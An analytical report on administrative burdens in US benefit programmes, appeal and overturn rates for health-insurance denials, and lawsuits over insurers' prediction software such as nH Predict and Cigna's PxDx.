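Automation also achieved some of what the state wanted. The share of SNAP cases that were overpaid fell sharply in Indiana after 2008 compared with the country as a whole, which suggests that some of those who stayed away did not qualify. Wu and Meyer weigh this against the loss of benefits among eligible people, which fell most heavily on those in greater need.

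This explanation fits some of the other research. The Pennsylvania food-benefit experiment studied new applicants, and the hurdles kept out the less needy. Homonoff and Somerville (2021), in *Program Recertification Costs*, studied people already on SNAP whose renewal interviews took place later than others'. Those who lost benefits because of the delay were as needy as the average participant, and a quarter of them stayed off the programme for more than a year. The office closures fit less well, since they affected people applying for disability benefits but still drove away the more deserving, possibly because a disability claim requires medical evidence and detailed forms, which makes it more like the twelve-hour form than the queue.

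Paperwork may cost too much to administer even when it deters the right people. Unrath examined a rule that made SNAP recipients file a report every quarter. Even if such frequent checks mostly remove people with higher earnings, they save less money than they cost to carry out. But if software makes each check nearly free for the agency, it no longer has a budgetary reason to stop, although recipients still have to find their payslips.

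### Doctors who stop taking patients

In US health care, doctors are often the ones who give up. After a visit, the doctor's office bills the insurer and may have to correct the bill, add records or appeal if the insurer refuses to pay. In *A Denial a Day Keeps the Doctor Away*, Dunn, Gottlieb and colleagues followed these exchanges for about 90 million visits from 2013 to 2015. Automated systems made most of the first decisions by applying payment and audit rules.

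Medicaid insurers refused at least part of 24% of bills on first submission, compared with 6.7% for Medicare and 4.1% for commercial insurers. Doctors lost 17.6% of the value of a typical Medicaid visit to money they never collected and the estimated cost of pursuing it, compared with 4.7% for Medicare and 2.4% for commercial insurance. Medicaid also paid less to begin with, about $102 for an average visit, while commercial insurers paid $183.

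Doctors were more likely to resubmit a bill when more money was at stake and when they had a better chance of getting it. The refusal model predicts the same of claimants. Doctors resubmitted fewer than half of the bills refused by Medicaid, but more than 60% of those refused by Medicare and commercial insurers.

A doctor who expects this trouble can avoid it by refusing Medicaid patients, which can leave people who had no part in the billing dispute without a doctor. To measure this effect, Dunn and colleagues followed doctors who moved between states with more and less troublesome Medicaid billing. An increase in billing losses of about 10 percentage points lowered the chance that a doctor accepted Medicaid patients by 0.8 percentage points. A typical difference in pay rates between states (one standard deviation) changed it by 0.6 points. When they compared clinics that the same medical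 group ran in different states, the figures were 1.5 points for billing trouble and 2.2 for pay. These changes are small relative to an acceptance rate of about 80%, but they suggest that billing trouble matters roughly as much as pay.

Refusals might also prevent fraud or unnecessary treatment, but Dunn and colleagues did not measure these benefits. They calculate that Medicaid could cut its payment rates by 10% and its refusals by 20%, keep the same number of doctors and save $10 a visit. On their account, refusals are worthwhile only if the benefits exceed $10 a visit.

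### Prior authorization for drugs

The best evidence that such hassle saves money comes from Medicare's drug insurance. In *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, Brot, Burn and colleagues (2024) studied people on low incomes who paid almost nothing for the drugs their plans covered. Medicare randomly assigned a plan to those who did not choose one, and 91% of them stayed in it. One plan might require prior authorization for a drug that another covered without it, so chance determined whether a patient's doctor had to fill in an authorization form.

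Prior authorization reduced the use of a drug by 26.9%, about as much as charging the patient $441 more per prescription. About half of the patients who went without the drug took a related one instead, and the other half took none. Brot and colleagues estimate that the restrictions in force from 2007 to 2015 saved $96 per person per year, or 3.6% of drug spending. The paperwork cost about $10, counting work at both the doctor's office and the insurer. They calculated that cost from earlier studies because they could not observe it directly, but the true cost would have to be almost ten times their estimate to cancel the saving.

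Whether patients lost more than the $86 difference is harder to establish. If the form deterred only the patients who valued the drug least, the lost medicines were worth about $56 per person per year to them, and a simple calculation would leave society about $30 better off. If it deterred patients at random, the loss was about $207, and the same calculation would leave society about $121 worse off. Direct evidence on patients' health was compatible with both serious harm and real improvement.

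The insurers mostly restricted expensive drugs with few users. Brot and colleagues calculate that extending the restrictions to every other drug would cost more in paperwork than it saved. An insurer that looks only at its own budget might still extend them once software cut its own share of the paperwork costs, because doctors would bear the remaining costs.

Doctors already report spending a lot of time on these requests. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,000 practising physicians in 2025, after insurers had pledged to simplify prior authorization. The AMA's *Only 1 in 3 doctors trusts insurers’ prior authorization promises* reports that the average physician completed 40 prior authorizations a week, which took 13 hours of physician and staff time, or about 20 minutes each. In the same survey, 79% of physicians said that patients abandon treatment because of difficulties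 with prior authorization, but this figure doesn't show how many patients do so. Medical Economics (2026) adds that 35% thought the insurers' criteria were rarely or never based on clinical evidence.

The AMA represents doctors and campaigns against prior authorization, and the hours are the doctors' own estimates. The hours also haven't obviously increased. Brot and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 20.4 hours per physician per week in 2009, though the two surveys may not have counted the same work.

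### What carries over to AI

None of these studies isolates the effect of modern AI. The research on office closures, SNAP letters and SNAP renewals is about paperwork and human help. The drug study covers forms that doctors mostly sent by fax. Indiana's call centres and the billing systems of 2013 to 2015 used older automation built on task queues and fixed rules. The AMA's figure covers all prior authorization, whether a person or a program reviewed the request.

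People's reasons for giving up carry over to language models better than the numbers do. An applicant who cannot find out why a claim failed faces the same difficulty whether the refusal came from a clerk, a fixed rule or a language model. But the 15% fall in SNAP enrolment also reflects lost documents and badly trained operators, which a better system could avoid. The type of programme matters too. *Complexity, errors, and administrative burdens*, a study of US unemployment insurance, finds that automation improves accuracy in simpler programmes but can increase errors in complex ones.

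AI could also remove hassle while keeping what makes some of it useful. Brot and colleagues suggest that hurdles work better when they draw out information, as a doctor's answers on a form do, than when they rely on the burden alone. They cite research on physical therapy in which most of the benefit came from monitoring and little from the effort of complying. If an insurer's software took the same facts directly from the medical record, the insurer could still refuse low-value treatment without the doctor having to spend 20 minutes on the form.

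## What appeal and overturn rates show about wrongful denials

A *wrongful denial* is a refusal of something the applicant was entitled to under the rules. Insurers don't report how many wrongful denials they issue, and when a person gives up, there is no record of whether the denial was wrong. The published figures instead cover the *appeal rate*, which is the share of denials that someone formally contests, and the *overturn rate*, which is the share of contested denials that the insurer or a later reviewer wholly or partly reverses.

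### Medicare Advantage in 2024

Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). They denied 4.1 million (7.7%) in full or in part. In a partial denial, an insurer might approve 10 of 14 therapy sessions. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, up from 7.5% in 2019, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

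UnitedHealth had the highest denial rate among the large insurers, at 12.8%, and Elevance the lowest, at 4.2%. But UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per enrollee and Elevance received 3.0, so each issued about 13 denials per 100 enrollees. So did Humana, which denied 5.8% of 2.2 requests per enrollee. An insurer that requires approval for many routine services will probably approve most of them, which lowers its denial rate but not its number of denials. Centene had both many requests and a high denial rate, and issued about 36 denials per 100 enrollees.

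Appeal rates varied even more. People appealed 1.6% of denials at Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals, and 19.9% at CVS. Kaiser reversed 51.0% of its appealed denials, while Centene reversed 95.5%.

Traditional Medicare denied a larger share of requests in 2024 (22.9%) but required far fewer of them, about 2 per 100 beneficiaries, so it issued roughly one denial for every 200 people. The higher denial rate is unsurprising because traditional Medicare requires prior authorization for only a few services, including some that are often cosmetic and some types of equipment that people had often used unnecessarily. The latest comparable appeals data are from 2022, when people appealed 6.4% of these denials and won 28.7% of those appeals. Overturn rates can't establish that traditional Medicare decides more accurately than the private insurers.

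### Why the overturn rate is not an error rate

Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests and 100 of those denials are wrong. Eighty of the wrongly denied patients appeal and win, and 20 of the other 900 appeal and lose. The overturn rate is 80%, although only 10% of the denials were wrong. Suppose instead that 800 of the denials were wrong and a representative sample of 100 patients appealed. The insurer would again reverse 80 of 100 appeals, so the appeal records would look the same in both cases.

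A reversal also doesn't prove that the original decision was a mistake. If a doctor's office leaves out a test result, the insurer may be right to deny the request and right to approve it once the result arrives. AHIP, the health insurers' trade association, says this often causes reversals, according to *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026). Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, told Connole that insurers should have to explain each reversal. Regulators could then tell which denials were wrong from the start and which involved a billing-code error or a change in the patient's condition.

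Insurers may reverse denials that they still consider correct. If an insurer upholds a denial on appeal, the case goes to an outside reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's star rating (Medicare's public quality score). KFF points out that an insurer expecting few appeals might prefer to grant them all.

Errors can also survive an appeal. The decision to stop paying for Millam's nursing-home stay survived two before a judge reversed it.

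### How wide the uncertainty is

The 2024 figures do set limits on the wrongful share, if we assume for the moment that every reversal corrected an error and every upheld denial was right. Multiplying the 11.5% appeal rate by the 80.7% overturn rate shows that insurers reversed about 9.3% of all denials. They upheld another 2.2%. Nobody contested the remaining 88.5%. If u is the share of uncontested denials that were wrong, then

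wrongful share of all denials = 9.3% + 88.5% × u.

| Uncontested denials that were wrong (u) | Wrongful share of all denials | Wrongful denials in 2024 | Share of wrongful denials that appeals corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.3% | 0.4 million | 100% |
| 5% | 13.7% | 0.6 million | 68% |
| 25% | 31.4% | 1.3 million | 30% |
| 80.7% | 80.7% | 3.3 million | 11.5% |
| 100% | 97.8% | 4.0 million | 9.5% |

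Every row fits the published data equally well. In the first row, appeals correct every mistake. In the fourth, denials that were not appealed are wrong as often as those that were, and appeals correct about one mistake in nine. The overturn rate equals the error rate only in that row. If some reversals followed new paperwork, the lower limit on the error rate falls below 9.3%, and if some upheld denials were wrong, the upper limit rises above 97.8%.

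The same calculation changes how one reads the inspector general's figures for care after a hospital stay. HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* is a companion to the June 2024 review of nursing-home requests described earlier. It covers two more expensive types of facility: rehabilitation hospitals, which provide intensive therapy, for instance after a stroke, and long-term care hospitals, which treat patients with several serious conditions. The appeal rates come from KFF's summary of both reviews.

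| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned | Share of all denials reversed | Upper limit on wrongful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing home | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Rehabilitation hospital | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |

Insurers reversed similar shares of all their denials for nursing homes (17%) and long-term care hospitals (13%), and the two ranges overlap almost entirely. They seem to make far more mistakes about nursing homes if judged by overturn rates alone. Overturn rates also varied widely between insurers, from 14% to 86% for rehabilitation hospitals.

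### What independent reviewers found

Almost all of the uncertainty comes from uncontested denials, and a random sample of denials can reduce it. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) sampled 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019, and kept 247 after removing ineligible cases.

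Specialists in Medicare's coverage rules checked each file, and a doctor reviewed those that depended on medical need. If the doctor considered the treatment unnecessary, the auditors accepted the denial, but if the doctor considered it necessary, a panel of three doctors had to agree before the auditors counted the denial as inappropriate. The estimate may be somewhat low because of this stricter test for inappropriate denials. The auditors also depended on the insurers for the medical records.

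They estimated that 13.3% of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 19.3%. That range, based on 247 files, is about ten percentage points wide, whereas the appeal figures for all 4.1 million denials in 2024 leave a range of almost 90 points.

The insurers corrected few of these mistakes within three months. In an estimated 2.8% of denials, the request met Medicare's rules and the denial was reversed in that time. So of every 100 denials, about 87 were justified under those rules, three were wrong but soon reversed, and ten were wrong and still in force three months later. Most uncontested denials were probably correct.

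Insurers reversed every appealed denial in the sample where the claim had met the rules. One denial that they had not reversed was for a $154 chest scan for a 68-year-old with a history of smoking and lung nodules. The insurer had asked for the results of earlier scans and refused the claim when the doctor didn't send them within a week, although the auditors found that it didn't need those results. This is the kind of small claim that the refusal model predicts people won't pursue.

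The audit also gives a rough test of AHIP's point about missing paperwork. In 2018, insurers reversed 86,193 of about 1.5 million prior authorization denials on appeal, or 5.7%. The auditors found that 2.8% of denials were both wrong and reversed, which is consistent with about half of all reversals following new documents. But the confidence interval for the 2.8% extends to 5.7%, and the auditors counted only reversals in the first three months, so nearly every reversal could have corrected a mistake.

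Some people would dispute that the whole 13.3% was wrongful, because many of these denials applied the insurers' own clinical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Medicare officials allowed extra criteria that did not contradict Medicare's rules, but their guidance was too vague for the auditors to tell which of the denials they would have permitted. Since 2024, a clearer rule has barred Medicare Advantage insurers from using prior authorization to make coverage more restrictive than traditional Medicare's. The rule makes such denials easier to call wrongful, but it may also have made them rarer. If the 13.3% rate still held in 2024, about 545,000 of that year's denials would have been wrongful. The true number could differ a good deal, because the rules and the appeal rate have changed since 2019.

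The auditors also examined denials of payment for treatment that patients had already received, and estimated that 18.1% of them should have been approvals. Most of these errors came from staff who overlooked something or from badly programmed systems. One reviewer refused to pay for a cancer patient's radiation treatment because of a missing authorization that was in fact in the file. Software that searched the file could have prevented that. In another case, software failed to send certain bills to a person for checking, and the insurer said the same fault may have affected 163 other bills. It discovered the fault only because the auditors had asked for one of the files.

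The inspector general's 2026 reviews give denial and overturn rates but no new estimate of how many denials were wrong. The 2019 sample combined all kinds of care, so it can't show whether denials of nursing-home care are wrong more often than other denials.

### The "90% error rate" of nH Predict

One of the best-known numbers about AI in health insurance, a "90% error rate", is an alleged overturn rate. Patients and their families are suing UnitedHealth over naviHealth's prediction tool, nH Predict, and their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company knew the tool had this error rate. They base this on a further allegation that more than 90% of denials are reversed, through the insurer's own appeal process or before a federal judge. They make that allegation "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but cannot yet prove.

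The 90% figure can only refer to appealed denials, because the plaintiffs also allege that roughly 0.2% of policyholders appeal. By their numbers, appeals reversed about 0.18% of all denials, and the share of denials that were wrongful could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. They took the 0.2% from KFF's 2021 data on marketplace plans, a different market discussed below.

UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies the allegation. The company adds that the 90% figure appears to relate to data for the whole Medicare Advantage market, including plans it does not run.

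Official figures published in June 2026, after the complaint but before this answer, make an overturn rate above 90% quite believable. In June 2024, naviHealth handled half of the nursing-home admission requests in the inspector general's review and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% of those insurers decided themselves. Insurers later reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed, according to HHS OIG. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed nursing-home denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. However, these figures cover requests to enter a nursing home, and many of the disputes over nH Predict began when the insurer stopped paying partway through a stay.

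Even a complete and accurate overturn rate would not measure NH Predict's error, which is the difference between the number of days of care it estimates and the number the patient needed. A denial also depends on how the insurer uses the estimate and on who reviews the case. An insurer could issue wrongful denials with an accurate model by treating an average stay as a limit, or avoid them with a poor model by checking each patient before it stopped paying.

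In *The AIgorithm That Said No*, Dinerstein (2026) cautions that reversals on appeal do not correspond to statistical error rates, but in a footnote compares the auditors' 13% with an "error rate" of 80% for the algorithm. The 13% is a share of all denials and the 80% is a share of appealed denials, so the comparison can't show that the algorithm did worse than human reviewers.

### Marketplace plans

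Appeals are extremely rare in the public marketplaces created by the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance reform. Insurers selling plans on the federal marketplace denied 19% of claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks in 2024, or about 85 million claims, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). Patients appealed 262,982 of these denials, about three in every thousand. Insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials, up from 56% a year earlier, according to the health reporter Heath, who cites KFF's previous analysis.

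Appeals thus reversed only about 0.1% of all denials. On the same assumptions as before, between 0.1% and 99.8% of denials were wrongful, which barely narrows the possible range.

Marketplace patients appeal far less often than Medicare Advantage patients and also win less often, although fewer appeals might be expected to mean stronger cases. The two sets of figures count different things, however. The marketplace data cover bills that arrive after treatment. Insurers cited medical necessity for only 5% of denials of these bills, gave administrative reasons, such as a duplicate or late bill, for 25%, and put 36% under "other". Many of these denials may be correct and cost the patient nothing. The count of denials is also uncertain. If a doctor's office corrects a rejected bill and the insurer pays it, the bill drops out of the count, but if the office files a new bill instead, the old one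 still counts as a denial even after the insurer has paid.

Patients can take some disputes to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds its decision. They did so in at least 5,881 cases, about 4% of the appeals they lost. Because the regulator withholds small numbers to protect privacy, KFF could not calculate how often these reviewers sided with the patient. Federal regulators were due to begin collecting marketplace data on prior authorization denials in 2026, which would make comparison with Medicare Advantage easier.

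### Learning from past denials

An uncorrected mistake can also affect later patients if an insurer uses its records to train software. Of the audit's 100 typical denials, 13 were wrong and insurers soon reversed three, which leaves 97 in the database that look correct, including ten that were not. A model trained to reproduce those decisions learns to refuse similar requests. If the insurer tests the model on other records from the same database, it scores the model as right for repeating such mistakes and wrong for avoiding them.

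The mistakes that remain in the records disproportionately involve patients who did not appeal, and Yaver notes that older people with cognitive decline may find it especially hard to appeal. Suppose two groups of patients receive the same number of wrongful denials, one group appeals half of them and the other a tenth, and every appeal succeeds. The records will then contain almost twice as many uncorrected mistakes about the second group, and a model trained on those records will tend to refuse that group more often.

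Real records may already contain such patterns. In the 2024 nursing-home review, insurers and their contractors denied 40% of requests for skilled care from people who already lived in a nursing home, compared with 11% for everyone else. HHS OIG recommended that Medicare find out why. A model trained on those decisions would learn the difference whether or not there is a good medical reason for it.

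Training on appeal outcomes instead of denials does not solve the problem, because only appealed cases have outcomes to learn from. If developers leave out uncontested denials, the model learns only from the unusual 11.5% that were appealed. If they label uncontested denials as correct, it learns that most denials are correct. Mello and colleagues add that a tool for predicting whether an appeal will succeed may rely on the insurer's past behaviour. A doctor's office using such a tool would contest fewer denials from an insurer that rarely overturns them, so the insurer would gain from rejecting appeals.

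Reviewers' habits can enter the data in a similar way. Some tools learn from which of their outputs staff accept. Mello and colleagues found that insurance staff often work under extreme time pressure and may struggle to spot errors. If a reviewer approves a mistaken recommendation to save time, such a tool is trained to treat that recommendation as correct.

An insurer that acts on a predicted length of stay can make the prediction seem to come true. If it stops paying on day 17 because a model predicted 17 days, a patient who cannot afford to stay will leave at about that time. If the insurer then adds that stay to its database, the prediction will look accurate, although the patient might have needed another month.

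Mello and colleagues warn that models could reinforce past denials, but they do not measure the size of this risk. They also report that many insurers do not document their models' accuracy, so some may not know whether their own models have done this. An insurer could check by having independent doctors review a random sample of its denials, as the inspector general did, and comparing their decisions with the model's. It would have to pay for the reviews and, if they uncovered mistakes, for more treatment.

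## Insurers' prediction software and the lawsuits over it

A lawsuit can reveal how an insurer uses its software, because a judge can order the company to hand over its records. Patients are suing UnitedHealth and Humana over naviHealth's nH Predict tool, and Cigna over a program called PxDx. The disputed "90% error rate" attributed to nH Predict is a share of appealed denials only. By September 2026, no court had decided whether software made the decisions at any of the three companies.

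### What nH Predict does

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In their original *Class Action Complaint* (2023) against UnitedHealth, the estates of two Wisconsin patients describe how it works. The tool takes the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function, and compares them with those of similar people in naviHealth's database. It then produces an estimate of the care needed, a length of stay and a target discharge date.

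Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, similarly says in Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* that the tool considers cognition, mobility and the ability to manage daily activities.

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth treats the predicted date as the date to stop paying, and that it disciplines or fires employees who depart from the prediction, whatever the patient needs. They say that Medicare Advantage patients are typically entitled to up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay, but rarely stay more than 14 days before UnitedHealth starts refusing to pay. By their account, the company saves both the cost of the care and the wages of the doctors who would have reviewed each case. The saving in wages is a fall in r in the refusal model.

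Internal company documents provide some evidence of pressure on staff. According to *Minnesota judge* (Hilton, 2025), STAT reported that the documents show managers setting clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. The target dates to 2023, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026).

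One per cent of a 17-day stay is about four hours, so the goal probably applied to an average over many patients. A team could meet it without ending anyone's stay too soon if the predictions were right on average, because early recoveries would offset late ones. But if the predictions were too low on average, staff could meet it only by ending stays that patients still needed. With such a target, the tool's accuracy matters much more than it would if staff could ignore the predictions.

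UnitedHealth maintains that the tool only guides care, and told Hilton that "coverage decisions are only made by medical directors – not by AI". That could be literally true and the plaintiffs could still be largely right, because a medical director might sign every refusal while the prediction determines which patients' files reach the director, and when. Settling the matter would require knowing whether directors would have made the same decisions without the prediction. Medicare guidance from February 2024 lets an algorithm assist with a coverage decision but not dictate it alone, according to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*.

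### The Senate investigation

In October 2024, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on Medicare Advantage insurers' denials of care after hospital stays. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, the report found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Hilton quotes the report's conclusion that denial rates "accelerated significantly once NaviHealth began managing post-acute care", particularly for nursing homes.

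This is good evidence that something changed when naviHealth arrived, but weaker evidence that the software caused the change. NaviHealth managed the care as well as supplying the prediction, so staff, procedures and incentives may all have changed at once. The pandemic began within a year and could have changed which patients needed nursing homes and how insurers reviewed their cases. Some of the additional denials may also have been correct, since some nursing homes had a history of keeping patients too long.

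The inspector general's June 2024 figures suggest a smaller difference, with naviHealth's denial rate three percentage points above that of insurers that decided requests themselves. But that comparison covers only nursing-home admissions, and the insurers that hired naviHealth may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fell at home in May 2022 and broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, he spent about a month without physical activity while the bones healed, then started physical therapy. UnitedHealth paid for his nursing home care from July 1 to July 20 and then stopped, saying more days there were not medically necessary. His therapist's notes still recorded weakness and reduced movement. The company rejected his appeal around August 1, partly because he could feed himself and needed little help with washing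 and grooming. Potter, a critic of the industry, writes that the family paid for nearly a year of care until Lokken died.

In its answer to the lawsuit, UnitedHealth Group admits that medical records show the fractures, that Lokken had therapy in early July and that his plan did not cover his care after the denial. It denies the plaintiffs' account of nH Predict. The admitted facts show that coverage was brief and that the family was left with the bill, but not what part the prediction played in the denial.

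#### The 2025 ruling

Lokken's estate and the estate of Dale Tetzloff filed the case in November 2023. In April 2024, the plaintiffs expanded it to seven claims under state law. UnitedHealth asked the judge, John Tunheim, to dismiss all of them, arguing that no plaintiff had finished Medicare's appeal process and that federal Medicare law overrides state law on the same subject.

Tunheim issued the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) on February 13, 2025. At that stage a judge has to assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling contains no finding about how UnitedHealth uses the tool.

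Patients normally have to complete every stage of a Medicare appeal before they can sue. Tunheim excused these plaintiffs, partly because a later payment could not repair the harm to people who had gone without care and become sicker or died. He also accepted that further appeals would be futile if, as the plaintiffs allege, UnitedHealth sends a new denial as soon as a patient wins an appeal and pays the few claims that reach the last stages. Those practices would prevent any claim from getting a final decision that a court could review.

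If the first of these allegations is true, the refusal model understates the burden on the patient, because in the model a successful contest ends the dispute. If the insurer issues a new denial after each loss, it spends only r each time, while the patient spends k again and may eventually give up despite having won every contest.

Tunheim then dismissed five of the seven claims. They would have required him to judge whether UnitedHealth's denials, or its way of reaching them, were reasonable, and Medicare's rules already govern that. He kept the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. To decide those two claims, the court only has to compare UnitedHealth's conduct with the company's coverage documents, which told members that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care.

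#### The fight over documents

UnitedHealth then tried to narrow what it had to disclose. It asked for the first stage of disclosure to cover only whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the eight named plaintiffs' cases, according to the legal research service Midpage's (2025) summary of a September 2025 order. According to the same summary, Tunheim had confirmed that the remaining contract claims cover only breaches of the coverage documents' terms.

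By the following March, the plaintiffs had won access to much more. A magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth on March 9, 2026 to produce records going back to January 2017, Becker's reports. They include:

- all documents that analyse or discuss nH Predict
- performance and pay records for care coordinators and medical directors
- documents about the company's internal AI review board
- the names of the coordinators and directors involved in denying care to 300 members of the proposed class
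- records about the savings on care that UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth

UnitedHealth had argued that records from before July 2019, when it began using the tool, were irrelevant. The judge disagreed and cited the Senate's finding. According to ArentFox Schiff, the older records could provide a baseline for measuring how the company's policies, incentives and staff evaluations changed once it had the tool. Such a comparison might separate the effect of the software from that of naviHealth's management, which the Senate's figures cannot do.

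The judge refused requests for nH Predict's source code, its underlying medical guidelines and all employee disciplinary records. The missing code may matter less than it seems, because the plaintiffs' case depends on what staff did with the predictions. Pay records and staff evaluations are better evidence of that than the code.

#### The late defence

On August 10, 2026, UnitedHealth asked to add a new defence based on the *filed rate doctrine* (UnitedHealth Group, *Defendants' Motion to Amend*, 2026). The doctrine bars courts from awarding damages that would in effect replace a regulator-approved price with a different one. UnitedHealth invoked it because the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their plans, paying for review by medical professionals but receiving something worth less.

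In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026), the patients' lawyers objected that the deadline for changes had passed more than a year earlier and that they had been describing this theory of damages since 2023. They also disputed that the doctrine applies. They argued that their complaint is about a missing service, and that Medicare could hardly have approved the use of nH Predict as part of the price unless UnitedHealth had disclosed it. To answer the defence, they would have to find out what the company told Medicare about the tool.

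Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins allowed the new defence on September 1, after a hearing, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). She did not decide whether the defence is correct. She gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their expert evidence and told both sides to propose new dates for the later steps. Before that, the plaintiffs had until December 31 to ask for *class certification*, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. When UnitedHealth filed its revised answer on September 4, no judge had certified a class or decided whether the company broke its promise.

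### Cigna's PxDx

The lawsuit over the PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") program is about how much attention a doctor gave each refusal of a payment claim. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs say that Cigna's doctors used the program to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

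According to the consultancy NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025), the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna denied more than 300,000 requests for payment through PxDx over two months in 2022, and that its doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 refusals would take 100 hours of doctors' time. If the figures are right, having a doctor approve each refusal added almost nothing to r. A requirement for human review protects claimants only if the reviewer reads the file.

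The plaintiffs are members of employers' health plans that Cigna administers. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits. After Cigna submitted a sworn statement from one of its own doctors, he also ruled that three of the six could not claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The case illustrates a difficulty in suing over software, since patients know that the insurer refused their claim, but usually only the insurer knows which program, if any, handled it.

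The other three kept a claim for breach of fiduciary duty and one under California's unfair competition law. One of them, Abdulhussein Abbas, left the case through a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of August 12, so two named plaintiffs remain. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by the time of another *Joint Stipulation* (2026) later that month. The two sides are coordinating witness interviews with a Connecticut class action that also concerns PxDx.

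### Humana and nH Predict

Humana also used naviHealth, and the lawsuit against Humana resembles the one against UnitedHealth. One plaintiff, Sharon Merkley, alleges that Humana denied the same care seven times within 30 days, each time after she had won an appeal. She says it denied her five more times after another hospital stay. Humana states in the *Rule 26(f) Report* (2025) that it "did not use nH Predict to make adverse coverage determinations" and that physicians decided each case individually.

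In August 2025, Judge Rebecca Grady Jennings of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky followed much of Tunheim's reasoning but let more of the case continue. Her *Memorandum Opinion & Order* allowed claims for unjust enrichment and fraud as well as the contract and good-faith claims. One sentence of the opinion describes the unjust enrichment claim as barred, but her reasoning and the final order let it proceed. Like Tunheim, she ruled on the assumption that the allegations were true.

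The parties were still gathering evidence in July 2026, according to the *Joint Status Report* (2026). The plaintiffs had told the court that they needed more time to seek class certification than the June 25 deadline allowed (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). Humana objects to a nationwide class that would probably include millions of people.

### What the plaintiffs would have to prove

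The tests below for the claims against Humana come from Kentucky law, as Jennings described it. The tests for the contract and good-faith claims against UnitedHealth are broadly similar.

| Claim | What the plaintiffs must prove | Insurers still facing it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The insurer broke a promise in its contract, and this caused a loss | UnitedHealth, Humana |
| Breach of good faith | The insurer's conduct deprived members of the bargain that both sides intended | UnitedHealth, Humana |
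| Unjust enrichment | The insurer gained at members' expense and unfairly kept the gain without giving value for it | Humana |
| Fraud by omission | The insurer had a duty to disclose its use of the tool and did not, and its silence led members to buy a plan and lose money | Humana |
| Breach of fiduciary duty | The insurer owed plan members loyalty and care when it decided claims, and its method of review fell short | Cigna |

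A contract claim can succeed without proof that any patient needed more care, because it depends on who made the decision. The promise includes the words "clinical services staff" as well as physicians, so UnitedHealth might argue that it kept the promise when a coordinator consulted the prediction and made the decision. The plaintiffs would reply that an employee who risks dismissal for disagreeing with a prediction is not making a decision. The pay and evaluation records could show which description is more accurate.

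The plaintiffs also need a way to measure their loss, and have proposed two alternatives, the cost of the care that UnitedHealth refused or a refund of part of the premium. Claiming the cost of care comes close to raising the question of whether the refusal was correct, which Tunheim held to be a matter for Medicare's rules. Claiming a partial refund avoids that question but faces the filed rate defence.

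A refund would also not reflect how much harm each member suffered. Carol Clemens, another plaintiff, was still largely unable to speak or to walk unaided when UnitedHealth stopped paying for her nursing home after ten days, according to her lawsuit. She went home, fell three days later and then suffered a severe brain bleed. By April 2024 she had spent $16,768 of her own money. If a court decided that review by a doctor was worth $5 a month, UnitedHealth would owe Clemens $60 for each year of membership, and it would owe the same to a member who had never needed a nursing home.

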